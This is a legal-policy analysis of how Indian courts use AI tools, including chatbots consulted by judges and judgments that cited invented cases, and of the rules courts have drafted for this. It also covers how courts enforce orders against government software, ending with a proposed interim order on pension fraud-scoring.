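The judges can still test the software simply, without reading any code, by checking how many people each rule flagged, how many of them were removed from the electoral roll, and how many were restored on appeal. The Commission and the tribunals hold the records needed for this. If spelling mismatches account for most of the successful appeals, the tribunals could allow the remaining spelling appeals in bulk, and the Commission could drop the spelling rule before it sends notices in the next state.

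## AI tools used by judges

The courts that may have to rule on the Election Commission's software also use software themselves, mostly to translate, transcribe and search. No Indian court appears to decide bail or sentences with risk scores, which estimate how likely a person is to reoffend or abscond. Some American courts do, and in *State v. Loomis* (2016) the Supreme Court of Wisconsin let a judge consider such a score at sentencing although the vendor kept its formula secret. In India, the problems have come from judges who consulted chatbots or relied on fake judgments generated by one.

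### What the tools do

| Tool | What it does | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|
| SUVAS | Translates judgments from English into Indian languages | In use at the Supreme Court |
| Transcription of arguments | Turns speech in the Supreme Court into text | In use for cases before five or more judges |
| Adalat AI | Turns speech in trial courts into text | Compulsory in Kerala for witness statements |
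| Filing checker | Finds defects in new filings | Prototype |
| LegRAA | Searches past judgments and analyses documents | Not yet in judges' routine use |
| SUPACE | Extracts the facts of a case and finds precedents | Experimental |

The Supreme Court writes its judgments in English, which most litigants cannot read. In March 2025 the law minister told the upper house of Parliament that the Court was using machine learning to translate its judgments into 18 Indian languages (Rajya Sabha, 2025). He also said the Court had given 200 advocates access to a tool for checking filings that it developed with the Indian Institute of Technology in Madras.

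Research tools have spread more slowly. The Supreme Court launched SUPACE in April 2021, according to a paper by National Law University Jodhpur, but the Hindi newspaper Jagran still described it as experimental in November 2026. SCC Online reports that judges have not adopted LegRAA in their routine work either.

Mistakes in translation and transcription can affect a case, even though both are clerical tasks. A Supreme Court judge has described software that translated "leave granted", meaning permission to appeal, into the Hindi for an approved holiday. Any lawyer would notice that mistake. A missing "not" in a witness's statement is more dangerous, because appeal judges never see the witness and rely on the written record. Criminal procedure requires the trial court to read a witness's statement back to him, which would catch most such errors if judges did it properly.

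Search and summary tools could influence a judge's decision, because the judge may never see what the software left out. Software that sorts pending cases does not decide guilt, but if it ranks a bail application low, the applicant waits longer in jail.

### Judges who consulted chatbots

In March 2023 Justice Anoop Chitkara of the Punjab and Haryana High Court asked ChatGPT about the law on bail when assailants act with cruelty, while considering bail for a man accused of taking part in a fatal assault. It replied that a judge might be less inclined to grant bail, or might set a very high amount. Chitkara refused bail, but wrote that he had referred to ChatGPT only to give a broader picture and not as an opinion on the merits.

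Jhalnia (2025) writes in *Bench and Bot* that the order caused a heated controversy about accountability. The exchange probably did not hurt the accused's case, since cruelty already counts against bail in Indian law. But the suggestion of a very high bail amount fits American practice better than Indian law, which forbids excessive bail bonds. Critics can point this out only because Chitkara disclosed the exchange.

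In 2024 Justice A Guneshwar Sharma of the Manipur High Court used Google and ChatGPT to find out how the state's village defence force worked, after the government's lawyers failed to explain it. He then ruled for a member whom the force had dismissed. The government should have supplied these facts about its own rules, and both sides should have been able to dispute them. The Delhi High Court had been stricter in August 2023, when the shoemaker Christian Louboutin offered ChatGPT's answers as evidence of its reputation. The judge held that such answers cannot be the basis for deciding a case and can at most help with preliminary research.

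### Judgments that cited invented cases

In December 2024 the Bengaluru bench of the Income Tax Appellate Tribunal ruled against Buckeye Trust in a dispute over about 6.7 billion rupees, and cited judgments that did not exist. The tribunal soon withdrew the order and listed the case for a fresh hearing. It is unclear who supplied the citations.

In March 2025 the Karnataka High Court found that a civil judge in Bengaluru had relied on Supreme Court judgments that did not exist. Neither side's lawyers had cited them. The High Court said the judge's conduct required further investigation.

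Chambers and Partners' *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Courts* describes *Gummadi Usha Rani v. Sure Mallikarjuna Rao*, a property dispute in Andhra Pradesh in which a trial court relied on precedents invented by AI. The High Court accepted that the cited judgments were fake, but upheld the order because it thought the legal principles were correct. In February 2026 two Supreme Court judges took a stricter view. They declared that basing a decision on fake judgments is misconduct, not merely an error, and asked the Attorney General and the Bar Council of India to respond.

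The High Court's approach has some merit, because a false citation does not make a correct order wrong, and the winning party did nothing wrong. But the losing party is entitled to the judge's own reasons, and a judge who cites a case without reading it has not given them.

Lawyers also submit invented cases. In December 2025 the Supreme Court discovered that a party to an insolvency dispute had filed a document containing many of them, and his lawyers apologised. Officials had also cited invented cases in the *KMG Wires* tax assessment. Opposing lawyers have good reason to check each other's citations, but they do not see the judge's until the judgment is issued.

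### The rules for judges

The Kerala High Court issued the first policy on judges' use of AI in July 2025. It bars judges from using AI to reach any finding, relief, order or judgment. According to Bar and Bench's *In a first, Kerala High Court issues policy for use of AI*, judges must also avoid cloud services such as ChatGPT unless the High Court or the Supreme Court has approved them, check every citation, and record each use and how a person verified the output. Jhalnia points out that the policy binds only the district courts. A High Court judge in Kerala could therefore do what Chitkara did without breaching it.

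The Supreme Court of India's *White Paper on AI* (November 2025) treated invented citations as a problem that had already occurred in India. According to LiveLaw's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence In Indian Judiciary*, the paper's examples include the Karnataka case. The white paper is not binding, and two High Courts issued their own rules in April 2026.

Gujarat's policy prohibits AI in decision-making, judicial reasoning, drafting orders, and bail and sentencing, according to ThePrint's *Gujarat HC bars AI use in decision-making, judgment drafting* (2026). Judges may still use it for research, translation and polishing the language of drafts if a qualified person checks the output. Scroll's *Gujarat HC bans use of artificial intelligence in judicial decision-making* adds that a breach counts as misconduct. Two days later, the registrar of the Punjab and Haryana High Court, where Chitkara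 had used ChatGPT, told district judges not to use such tools for judgments or legal research, News Arena India (2026) reported.

The ban on using AI for research will be hard to enforce because commercial case-law databases now have AI built in. Judges who use these databases may break the rule without knowing it, or know and not mention it. Kerala's requirement to record each use seems more sensible, since it lets judges be open about using AI.

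### The Supreme Court's draft

The most ambitious set of rules is the Supreme Court of India's *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Courts, 2026* (2026), which its AI Committee published on 3 June 2026. The rules were still a draft in late November. They would cover every court and tribunal, including the Supreme Court. Regulation 1(2) lets each Chief Justice choose when the rules take effect, with no deadline, presumably because the Supreme Court has no administrative control over the High Courts.

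Regulation 20 bars courts from using risk scores for any purpose, including deciding bail and assessing witnesses' credibility, and from using AI to predict how a party or an accused person will behave. No authority may relax these prohibitions. Regulation 16 also rules out software that predicts the outcome of disputes, although the government's plan for digital courts includes such a tool for litigants, according to SCC Online.

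Other parts of the draft are looser:

- A court officer must check AI output before using it, but may skip the check if he records his reasons (Regulation 8(3)).
- AI may advise on sentencing if a human judge evaluates the advice independently (Regulation 20(1)(c)).
- Courts must audit their systems in-house every year, and may not share code or data with outsiders for an audit elsewhere (Regulation 38).
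- The only new remedy for a person harmed by a prohibited use is an application to the court that used the software (Regulation 52), though any other legal remedy stays open (Regulation 53).

The draft is also inconsistent about language models. Regulation 20(1)(e) forbids any "unexplainable" system in a process that may materially affect a person's rights. The draft calls a system explainable if it can give an understandable account of the factors and weightings behind its output. Language models cannot reliably do that, yet Regulation 19 permits AI for legal research and document summaries, which language models now usually provide. Read literally, Regulation 20 forbids most of what Regulation 19 allows. The committee could resolve the conflict by requiring systems that evaluate people to explain their output, and systems that search or summarise to give sources that a judge can check.

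Regulation 20 would probably allow Chitkara's question, because he asked about the law in general, not the accused. He would have needed approval to use the tool, and Regulation 43 would have required him to tell the parties if the tool materially assisted the court in a way that might affect the proceedings. This duty to disclose may be the most useful rule in the draft, since a lawyer can respond to a chatbot's account of the law only if she knows the judge has read it.

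The association of advocates who file cases in the Supreme Court urged caution in July, according to LiveLaw's *SCAORA Submits Recommendations On Supreme Court's Draft AI Regulations, Raises Concerns* (2026).

### Petitions for binding rules

The Court has preferred to write rules through its committee rather than in a judgment. In December 2025 it declined to hear a petition seeking guidelines on AI in the judiciary, and the petitioner withdrew it. Chief Justice Surya Kant said judges were already cautious and did not want AI to overpower their decisions.

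On 13 August 2026 a bench that he led also declined to regulate AI use by the central and state governments, and asked the central government to consider the petitioner's proposals (Shrivastava, 2026, *Supreme Court Declines Plea Seeking Regulation Of AI Use*). That refusal is easier to defend, because a court decides better with a particular system and victim before it, and because the judges agreed the same day to hear Rahim's petition about facial recognition.

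Sahdev (2026), in *Supreme Court AI rules*, accuses the Court of hypocrisy for protecting judges and litigants from opaque software while leaving everyone else exposed to it. He is unfair about who benefits, because many bail applicants are poor, but the comparison is a good one. If the pension department were a court, draft Regulation 20(1)(e) would forbid it to stop the widow's money on the basis of a score it could not explain. A lawyer could not cite a draft about courts as a precedent against a department, but she could still ask why fairness requires an explanation in a courtroom and not in a pension office.

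### Why proportionality fits badly

The four-question proportionality test is designed for a measure that one body adopts and another reviews. When a High Court makes transcription software compulsory, a litigant who objects has to petition the same High Court. Judges do sometimes rule against their own institution, as in 2019, when five Supreme Court judges heard an appeal filed by the Court's own information officer and held that the Right to Information Act covers the Chief Justice's office. But that case was about the meaning of a statute. Judges deciding whether a tool is necessary would have to weigh their colleagues' workload, which they share.

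Justice P S Narasimha heads the committee that drafted the regulations, according to Supreme Court Observer's *Order in the Digital Court*, and he also sat on the bench that declared reliance on fake judgments to be misconduct. Nothing suggests that he acted improperly, and a judge who has seen the problem in a real case may write better rules. But if someone challenges the regulations, another judge of his court will have to assess them.

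A second obstacle arises when a judge uses AI to help decide a case. In *Naresh Shridhar Mirajkar v. State of Maharashtra* (1966), journalists complained that a Bombay High Court judge had violated their freedom of speech by stopping them from reporting a witness's evidence. The majority of a nine-judge bench held that a judge's order in a case before him does not violate fundamental rights, and that a party who thinks it wrong must appeal. In 2015 the Supreme Court held that the High Courts cannot quash civil courts' orders by writ under Article 226, though they can correct them under a narrower power of supervision.

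The rule is sensible because without it every losing party could start again with a fundamental rights petition. But it has exceptions. In 1988 a seven-judge bench of the Supreme Court withdrew a direction that the Court had given in the corruption case against the politician A R Antulay, because the direction had violated his rights. A litigant who suspects that a judge used a chatbot would have little chance of qualifying for that exception.

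Regulation 12 of the draft, headed "Proportionality", requires the use of AI to suit the nature and risk of the task, but it does not require checking whether a less harmful method would do. Regulation 48(3) comes closer to a necessity test by favouring systems that achieve their purpose with less personal data. Regulation 16 applies the test to restrictions on AI instead of to the AI itself. It presumes that courts should adopt AI, and a court that refuses must give written reasons and limit the refusal to what its concern requires. A judge who doubts a tool would therefore have to justify refusing it, although Barak's rule places the burden of justification on the state.

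### What binds a judge instead

Article 21 guarantees a fair trial, and natural justice lets each party answer the material that the judge relies on. Judges have always been free to look up the law alone, but they may not privately collect facts about the case, and a chatbot's answer can mix law with factual claims. For example, "Courts treat cruelty as a ground for refusing bail" is a statement about law, while "cruel offenders are dangerous if released" is a claim about people that the accused should be able to contest. A judge who wants to use such an answer can put it to both lawyers in open court, which takes a few minutes.

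In *Bombay Municipal Corporation v. Dhondu Narayan Chowdhary* (1965), the Supreme Court held that nobody may ordinarily delegate judicial power unless the law allows it. In 1959 it had set aside a decision on bus routes in Andhra Pradesh because one official had heard the objections and another had decided the matter, which made the hearing "an empty formality". The same reasoning would apply to a judge who read only a machine's summary of the arguments.

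Judges can compare AI tools to the law clerks who have long summarised files and drafted passages for them, and the comparison holds for a judge who reads the papers afterwards. But she can ask a clerk why he left something out. A clerk's bad habits also affect one judge, whereas a fault in a shared tool can turn up in thousands of courtrooms, where each judge will see it as an isolated slip.

The rule against delegation is hard to enforce because it depends on what the judge did. Jhalnia worries that human review will become mere approval as judges get used to the tools' convenience. Election officials in West Bengal had about half a minute for each notice they signed, and a judge with a hundred matters on her list may be tempted to give an AI summary as little time.

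A litigant can appeal without knowing how the judge worked, because the higher court looks at the order itself. That makes an appeal the best remedy for a wrong result, but it costs money and takes time, and a person refused bail meanwhile waits in jail. A litigant who loses in the Supreme Court has no further appeal and can only ask the same court to reconsider.

High Courts control district judges and can discipline them, so the AI policies of the Gujarat High Court and the Punjab and Haryana High Court have some force in the lower courts. Judges of the High Courts and the Supreme Court, however, can be removed only if both houses of Parliament vote for it by a special majority.

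### What the backlog justifies

Indian courts have more than 50 million pending cases, which would take over 300 years to clear at the present pace, according to Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government. This implies that the backlog shrinks by only about 170,000 cases a year, so finishing slightly more cases would greatly reduce the time needed. For example, if courts now finished 20 million cases a year and software helped them finish 5 per cent more, with no rise in new filings, the backlog would shrink by nearly 1.2 million a year and disappear in about 43 years.

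The argument for judges using AI is strong even if the software saves little time on each case. Delay itself violates rights, because the Supreme Court has treated a speedy trial as part of Article 21 since 1979. Many of India's prisoners are still awaiting trial, and a judge who refused a reliable transcription tool out of caution would prolong their wait.

Software that is easy to check can deliver much of that gain. In many trial courts the judge dictates each witness's answers to a typist, so automatic transcription saves time whenever a witness testifies, and the witness and both lawyers are present to correct mistakes. But software cannot fix delays caused by judicial vacancies or absent lawyers.

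The largest time savings come from software that does part of the judging. Jhalnia reports that Brazil's VICTOR system takes 5 seconds, instead of 44 minutes, to check whether an appeal raises an issue of general importance. India's Supreme Court had more than 93,000 pending matters in March 2026, according to Chambers and Partners. At the Brazilian pace, checking them all would take about 68,000 hours by hand and about 130 hours by machine. But that check helps determine whether the court will hear an appeal, and if the software wrongly screens one out, the person who filed it has no higher court to turn to. The Court could safely get much of the benefit by letting software pick appeals for an early hearing, while a judge still reads every appeal before rejecting it.

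## What courts can order and whether it is obeyed

A High Court can discipline a district judge who ignores its AI policy, but pension clerks and police officers answer to the government, so judges who order a department to change its software depend on officials to do it. If the officials refuse, the judges can punish them for contempt of court with up to six months in prison and a fine of up to 2,000 rupees, one month of the widow's pension. Over the past thirty years, officials have carried out some orders and ignored others for years, partly because of how the judges designed them.

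### The remedies

If a law fails the proportionality test, a court can strike it down (declare it void) or read it down (keep it but interpret it narrowly enough to be constitutional). For example, a judge could read a power to "verify eligibility" as letting the pension department use a fraud score to choose whom to visit, but not to stop a payment. Reading down often suits software because much of the harm comes from what officials do with the output.

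Either ruling can take years, so claimants usually ask for an interim stay, which suspends the measure while the case continues. Judges consider whether the claimant has an arguable case, which side would suffer more from waiting, and whether money could repair the harm later. A departmental circular is easier to stay than a statute, which judges presume is valid and rarely suspend. The Supreme Court, for example, declined to suspend the Data Protection Act.

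A court can also stop officials from using information they obtained unlawfully. In October 2026 the Supreme Court set aside a police notice demanding extensive data about a journalist's account from the social media company X, and barred the police from using the data against him, according to IANS's *SC quashes Ghaziabad Police notice to X* (2026). The same remedy would suit someone the police had identified through an unlawful face scan.

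An ordinary mandamus orders an official to perform a legal duty, and the case then ends. Under a continuing mandamus, the court keeps the case open and calls officials back to report. It may also appoint a committee or commissioners to find facts. The Supreme Court named the practice in *Vineet Narain v. Union of India* (1997), when it supervised an investigation into alleged payments to politicians. Supervision can be hard to end, and a case about forests that began in 1995 has run for three decades.

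The Supreme Court used Article 142 for the West Bengal voter cases and the protest amnesty, but High Courts cannot use it and have to rely on Article 226. In 1998 five Supreme Court judges held that Article 142 lets the Court supplement a statute but not override one. The Court therefore could not use it to suspend a lawyer's licence, because Parliament had given that power to the bar councils.

### Filling a gap until Parliament acts

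In 1992 a group of men in Rajasthan raped Bhanwari Devi, a social worker who had tried to prevent a child marriage. No statute dealt with sexual harassment at work, so activists asked the Supreme Court to protect working women. In *Vishaka v. State of Rajasthan* (Supreme Court of India, 1997), three judges accepted that this was primarily the job of the legislature and the executive, but wrote guidelines to fill the "legislative vacuum" until Parliament passed a law. Employers had to set up complaints committees headed by a woman. At least half the members had to be women, and the committee had to include someone from outside the organisation.

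The judges in *Vishaka* relied on Article 32, which covers only fundamental rights, and declared their guidelines binding on everyone under Article 141, although lawyers sometimes cite the judgment as an Article 142 case. A petitioner who wants similar guidelines for automated decision systems would therefore have to show that the software threatens a fundamental right. In 2012 the Court was still complaining that many states had not implemented the *Vishaka* guidelines properly. Parliament replaced them with an Act in 2013, sixteen years after the judgment.

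The phone-tapping safeguards of December 1996 were an earlier use of the same method. Only a home secretary could normally approve a tap. An order lapsed after two months unless the government renewed it, and could last no more than six months in total. The authority that issued an order had to send it to a review committee within a week, and the committee had two months to check whether it was lawful. If the committee found the order unlawful, it had to cancel it and have the recordings destroyed. The national committee consists of the cabinet secretary, the law secretary and the telecom secretary, and each state has its own committee of senior officials.

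The government later wrote these safeguards into its telegraph rules, so it formally complied. But in 2018 an expert committee led by the retired judge B N Srikrishna reported that the review committee met every two months and had 15,000 to 18,000 orders to review each time. In an eight-hour meeting, that leaves less than two seconds for each order. The members are also colleagues of the officials whose orders they review, and nobody tells people that the state has tapped their phones. The Bombay businessman whose recordings the High Court ordered destroyed could complain only because the Bureau prosecuted him.

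### School meals

In 2001 a civil liberties group, the People's Union for Civil Liberties, petitioned the Supreme Court because people in drought-stricken Rajasthan were going hungry while the government held about 60 million tonnes of grain. On 28 November the Court ordered states to serve every child in a government primary school a cooked meal on at least 200 days a year. Each meal needed at least 300 calories and 8 to 12 grams of protein. States had up to six months to comply.

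Many states missed the deadline. In May 2002 the Court appointed two former senior civil servants, N C Saxena and S R Sankaran, as commissioners to monitor its orders. It also warned that it would hold each state's chief secretary responsible if the state kept failing to comply. The commissioners, who had a small staff and advisers in the states, published reports showing which governments had failed to serve the meals, and the Court kept returning to the matter. Some large states began serving meals only around 2005, but by the early 2010s the programme was feeding more than 100 million children. The Court closed the case in 2017, after Parliament had passed the National Food Security Act.

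The judges who ordered school meals had unusual advantages. The government already had the grain in storage, Tamil Nadu had served school meals since 1982, and feeding children wins votes. A court that tells a department to stop using software it has paid for can expect less help from politicians.

### The interim Aadhaar orders

The Supreme Court's interim orders on Aadhaar asked officials to hold back a programme that the government wanted. Justice Chandrachud set them out in his dissent in the Supreme Court of India's 2018 ruling:

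| Date | What the Court ordered |
|---|---|
| 23 September 2013 | Nobody should suffer for lack of an Aadhaar card, even if an authority has made it mandatory |
| 24 March 2014 | All authorities must change forms and circulars that require the number |
| 16 March 2015 | The central and state governments should adhere to the 2013 order |
| 11 August 2015 | Officials may use Aadhaar only for subsidised food, kerosene and cooking gas, and must publicise that it is not mandatory |
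| 15 October 2015 | Officials may also use it for the rural jobs scheme, pensions, basic bank accounts and provident funds, but it stays voluntary |

By March 2015 the Supreme Court had heard that some authorities were still insisting on Aadhaar. It wrote, "We do not propose to go into the specific instances", and relied on the government's lawyers to pass on its instructions. In October 2015 it enlarged the list of permitted uses of Aadhaar. Petitioners had begun filing contempt petitions in 2014, and several were still pending in 2018.

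After the Aadhaar Act came into force in 2016, ministries issued many notifications making the number compulsory. The government argued that the Court's interim orders no longer applied, because they concerned a programme based on executive instructions and Parliament had since passed a law. Chandrachud answered that nothing in the Act overrode the orders and that the government should have asked the Court to change them. He called its conduct a "brazen disregard of our interim orders". The majority held that officials had not violated the orders.

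The government's defence is arguable for the period after the Act, but it does not cover the complaints that had reached the Court by March 2015. The Court also treated its restrictions as still in force in September 2016, when two judges suspended letters that made Aadhaar compulsory for certain scholarships and told a ministry to remove the requirement from a website. An order to change a website is much easier to enforce, because anyone can check whether the ministry has obeyed.

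### Prosecutions under a law that no longer existed

Section 66A of the Information Technology Act made it a crime to send offensive messages online. The Supreme Court struck it down on 24 March 2015 in *Shreya Singhal v. Union of India*, but police continued to register cases under it. ThePrint reported that a court in West Bengal directed the police to investigate one such case in June 2016.

The People's Union for Civil Liberties went back to the Supreme Court, which in February 2019 ordered that copies of the ruling go to every district court and, through the state governments, to the police. In July 2021 the group told the judges that 229 cases had been pending in eleven states when the court struck down the section, and that police had registered 1,307 new ones since (NDTV (2021)). It relied on a private count because no government agency had published one. Nine days later the Home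 Ministry told the states to stop registering cases under the section and withdraw the existing ones, according to Supreme Court Observer's *Implementation of S.66A IT Act* and JURIST's *India Ministry blocks registration of cases under Section 66A* (2021).

The central government's October 2022 status report showed over 900 cases registered under Section 66A after the ruling, according to Lokmat Times' *Over 900 cases registered even after SC struck down Sec 66A* (2022). In *Peoples Union for Civil Liberties v. Union of India* (Supreme Court of India, 2022), three judges then declared that every reference to Section 66A in a pending case "shall stand deleted". This was more useful than circulating copies of the ruling because it took effect without any action by a police officer. The judges also ordered police chiefs to instruct their forces, and required any publication that prints the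 section to say that it is unconstitutional. But they closed the case the same day and did not require anyone to report back. No reliable later count seems to exist. Parliament removed the section from the Act in 2023.

Most of this probably came from ignorance, since the printed Act still contained the section. Software would make the problem worse, because a matching program will keep flagging people after a court strikes down its rule until somebody switches it off, and other departments will keep the flags it has already sent them. The order therefore has to cover the flags as well as the rule.

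### Publishing internet shutdowns

In the Kashmir internet case, *Anuradha Bhasin v. Union of India* (2020), the Supreme Court required governments to publish every order that suspends the internet, so that people could challenge it. Pillai, in *The Sovereign and the Server*, attributes part of the fall in shutdowns to the ruling. There were 136 shutdowns in 2018, 54 in 2025 and 28 in 2026 by mid-August. Jammu and Kashmir accounts for 449 of the 930 shutdowns recorded since 2012, so events there may explain much of the change.

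Governments were worse at obeying the duty to publish. The counts come from the Software Freedom Law Center, a private group that began its tracker because official data was hard to get. A parliamentary committee found in December 2021 that neither the Home Ministry nor the telecom department kept records of shutdowns. In 2022, officials in West Bengal did not follow the procedure when they cut off the internet in eight districts for some hours each day to stop examination papers from leaking. The state's High Court suspended the order after three days, and access returned. In that case, publication mattered less than a quick stay, which a handful of phone companies could carry out at once.

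In May 2020 the Court set up a special committee to decide whether to restore fast mobile internet in Kashmir. Its members were the central home secretary, the telecom secretary and the chief secretary of the territory, so officials were again reviewing the government's own decisions. Fast service returned in February 2021, eighteen months after the shutdown began. In 2024 the Court was still telling the administration to publish the review orders.

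### The Pegasus committee

In July 2021 journalists reported that someone had used Pegasus, an Israeli company's spyware that can take over a phone, against Indian reporters, politicians and activists. The government refused to tell the Supreme Court whether it had used the software, citing national security. On 27 October 2021 the Court appointed three technical experts to investigate, supervised by R V Raveendran, a retired Supreme Court judge.

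The committee examined 29 phones and found malware on five, but could not establish that it was Pegasus. When the judges opened the report in August 2022, they said the government had not cooperated, and they kept the report sealed. In April 2025 the judges said they would not publish anything that touched on national security but might tell individuals whether their phones had been affected. There appears to be no final ruling.

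The experts were qualified, but the key question was whether any Indian agency had bought the spyware, and only the government could answer it. The Court could have ordered the government to answer under oath, or counted its refusal to answer against it, as the Bombay judges did with the missing phone-tapping records.

### Software that asked a woman to blink

In July 2023 Pragya Prasun, an acid attack survivor, tried to open an account at an ICICI Bank branch. NDTV's *She Could Not Blink For Bank KYC* describes how staff insisted that she blink for the identity software, which she could not do. Such software asks for a blink to check that it is photographing a live person. The Reserve Bank told the Supreme Court that its rules had never required blinking, so banks had in effect imposed the requirement themselves through their choice of software.

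In *Pragya Prasun and Others v. Union of India and Others* (Supreme Court of India, 2025), two judges ruled on her petition together with one by Amar Jain, a blind lawyer. On 30 April 2025 they held that digital access is part of the right to life and issued 20 directions, based mainly on India's disability statute. Three of them could be reused for other automated decisions:

- Regulated companies must undergo periodic accessibility audits and have blind people test new features.
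- Each department must appoint an officer responsible for digital accessibility.
- A human officer must have the power to override an automated rejection when accessibility problems caused it.

The judges then closed both cases. The telecom department sent its licensees a circular about the ruling within two weeks. In August, the Reserve Bank of India told companies to comply "as applicable" in the one operative sentence of *Compliance with Hon'ble Supreme Court Order dated April 30, 2025* (2025). It also added accessibility safeguards to its identity-check rules, according to Taxscan. But in November 2026 Jain returned to the Court because many blind people still could not complete Aadhaar's face check on their own. Mohanty (2026) reports in *SC warns Centre, UIDAI of contempt over lack of accessible Aadhaar authentication* that the judges threatened the government and the Aadhaar authority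 with contempt unless they gave a fixed timeline.

The failure came to light after eighteen months, and only because a petitioner had the skill and patience to return to court. Two weeks after Jain's hearing, the Court asked the government and the body that runs the civil service examination for a timeline on screen-reading software for blind candidates, according to Deccan Chronicle's *SC Asks UPSC To Resolve Software Issue For Visually Impaired Candidates* (2026).

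Court supervision does not guarantee speed either. In a related case, the Court ordered the government on 8 November 2024 to write mandatory accessibility rules. *SC tells Centre to discuss disability act with experts* (Mohanty, 2026) shows that the government had still not finalised them in late July 2026.

### What made orders effective

| Order | Outside body with staff | Published figures | Repeat hearings | Official answerable | Outcome |
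|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone tapping (1996) | No | No | No | Home secretary signs | Obeyed on paper |
| School meals (2001) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Chief secretaries | Obeyed, often years late |
| Aadhaar limits (2013–15) | No | No | Yes | None | Widely disregarded, in the dissent's view |
| Section 66A (2015) | No | Private count | From 2019 | Police chiefs, from 2022 | Cases continued for at least six years |
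| Shutdown orders (2020) | No | Private count | Few | None | Fewer shutdowns, patchy publication |
| Pegasus (2021) | Yes | No | Few | None | No answer about the state's role |
| Digital access (2025) | No | No | From 2026 | Officer in each department | Partly obeyed |

Only the school meals order, which succeeded, combined all four features. One success is weak evidence that these features matter, especially when politicians also wanted the meals, but the failures also suggest that they do. The Pegasus committee had staff but published nothing. The Aadhaar judges held several hearings without asking any particular official to explain a breach.

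Courts can more easily enforce an order against one identifiable person than against several thousand police stations. In July 2026 the Supreme Court found that the acting director of AIIMS, Delhi's leading public hospital, had not followed a direction. The director apologised, and the judges withdrew a contempt notice the same day, according to Roy in *Supreme Court withdraws contempt notice to AIIMS Acting Director after apology*.

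Timing matters as much as any of the four features. By August, the tribunals in West Bengal had restored most of the deleted voters whose appeals they had decided, but the election was already over. Telangana was told to verify its cancelled food cards only after families had gone years without them, and the police have installed more cameras while Masood's challenge to facial recognition has been pending. An early, temporary order can therefore help a claimant more than a better-reasoned final judgment.

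### An order for the pension software

Suppose the widow reaches the High Court in the week her pension stops, before any official has visited the 20,000 pensioners whom the software flagged. The judge cannot yet decide whether the model is constitutional, but could make an interim order along these lines:

1. The department resumes the 20,000 pensions within 14 days and pays the arrears. It may use the score to choose whom to visit, but may not stop a payment because of it.
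2. The secretary in charge of the department signs every affidavit and answers for any breach.
3. Within 60 days the department publishes an impact assessment. It states which law authorises the software, what data it uses, which alternatives officials considered and at what cost, and which groups are most likely to suffer from mistakes. The department must justify each passage it blacks out.
4. Within 90 days officials visit 400 flagged pensioners without knowing their scores. A statistician from a public university picks them at random. The department publishes the share who turned out to qualify.
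5. Before stopping any pension, the department sends a notice in the pensioner's own language that lists the evidence against her and allows 21 days for a reply, in writing or in person.
6. An officer who has the power to disregard the score visits her and signs a decision with reasons. Each month the department publishes how many cases each officer decided and how often officers disagreed with the software.
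7. A commissioner with two assistants, chosen by the court and paid by the department, receives complaints and reports every three months.
8. The court hears the case again in six months. If the department has not published the assessment and the error rate by then, it must stop using the score.

The fourth clause's sample of 400 visits would cost only 80,000 rupees at 200 rupees a visit, as much as the department pays 40 pensioners in a month. If 40 per cent of the flagged pensioners qualify, the sample's estimate will be within about five percentage points of that figure 19 times out of 20. Comparing widows with other pensioners would take about 400 visits to each group. The sample does not cover ineligible people whom the software missed. Only about 18 in every 1,000 unflagged pensioners are ineligible, so 400 visits among them would find about seven, too few for a precise estimate.

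Most of the clauses have some precedent. The officer's power to override comes from *Pragya Prasun*, the notice period from the Reserve Bank's rules on fraud labels, and the commissioner from the school meals case. Under the last clause, permission ends if officials do nothing by the deadline, as it does under the two-month limit on phone-tapping orders. The impact assessment has the least support in Indian case law, although the English judges in *Bridges* treated a defective one as a ground for ruling against the police.

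The state would appeal against the first clause immediately. It could fairly argue that it would pay 48 million rupees to ineligible people during the two months of visits and would not recover most of it. The judge could compromise by restoring a pension only when the pensioner signs a short declaration that she qualifies. That would deter some ineligible people but also exclude those who cannot read the form or never hear of it, so the commissioner would need to help them.

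### Whether judges should write such orders

Critics object that judges who write general rules are legislating, although nobody elected them and they have heard only the parties to one case. In June 2026 the Karnataka High Court issued an accessibility code in a case involving a private school. The code covers government offices, private buildings, hospitals, banks and digital platforms (James 2026, *Karnataka High Court Issues 'Universal Accessibility' SOP*), most of which presumably had no chance to comment. Judges also make mistakes when they write such rules. In July 2017 two Supreme Court judges ordered every district to set up volunteer committees to screen complaints of cruelty against wives before the police made arrests. Three judges of the court withdrew the committees in September 2018 because criminal procedure was a matter for the legislature.

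Defenders of *Vishaka* reply that such rules last only until Parliament acts, so the legislature keeps the final say. In March 2023, for example, the Supreme Court put the Chief Justice on the panel that selects election commissioners until Parliament made a law. Parliament passed one that December and replaced the Chief Justice with a government minister. Critics can answer that judge-made rules let Parliament delay legislating, as it did for sixteen years after *Vishaka*, though it had also passed no law on sexual harassment at work in the fifty years before the judgment.

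The objection is much weaker against an order like the widow's. Such an order binds one department, which is before the court, and requires it to show that it meets duties the Constitution already imposes. A national code for all government software, issued by two judges after a few hearings, would be far harder to defend.

A second objection comes from the American legal theorist Lon Fuller, whom Chandrachud cited in his Aadhaar dissent. Fuller thought that courts handle some problems badly because they are like a spider's web, in which a pull on one strand changes the tension in all the others. If a judge orders home visits for pensioners, the department may take the inspectors from another scheme, and nobody in court represents the people who depend on that scheme. This is a good reason to leave staffing to the department and let it ask for changes at the next hearing. It is also a reason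 to prefer an interim order with a review date to a detailed final one.

Judges may also lack the technical knowledge to supervise software. The Aadhaar ruling gives some support to this worry, since the majority accepted the 99.76 per cent figure without establishing what it measured. But judges don't need engineering skill to ask what a percentage measures. A court can appoint a statistician to check the department's method, and it can keep the questions simple. A judge who cannot follow how a model weighs electricity bills can still understand that officials visited 400 people and found 160 who should have been paid.
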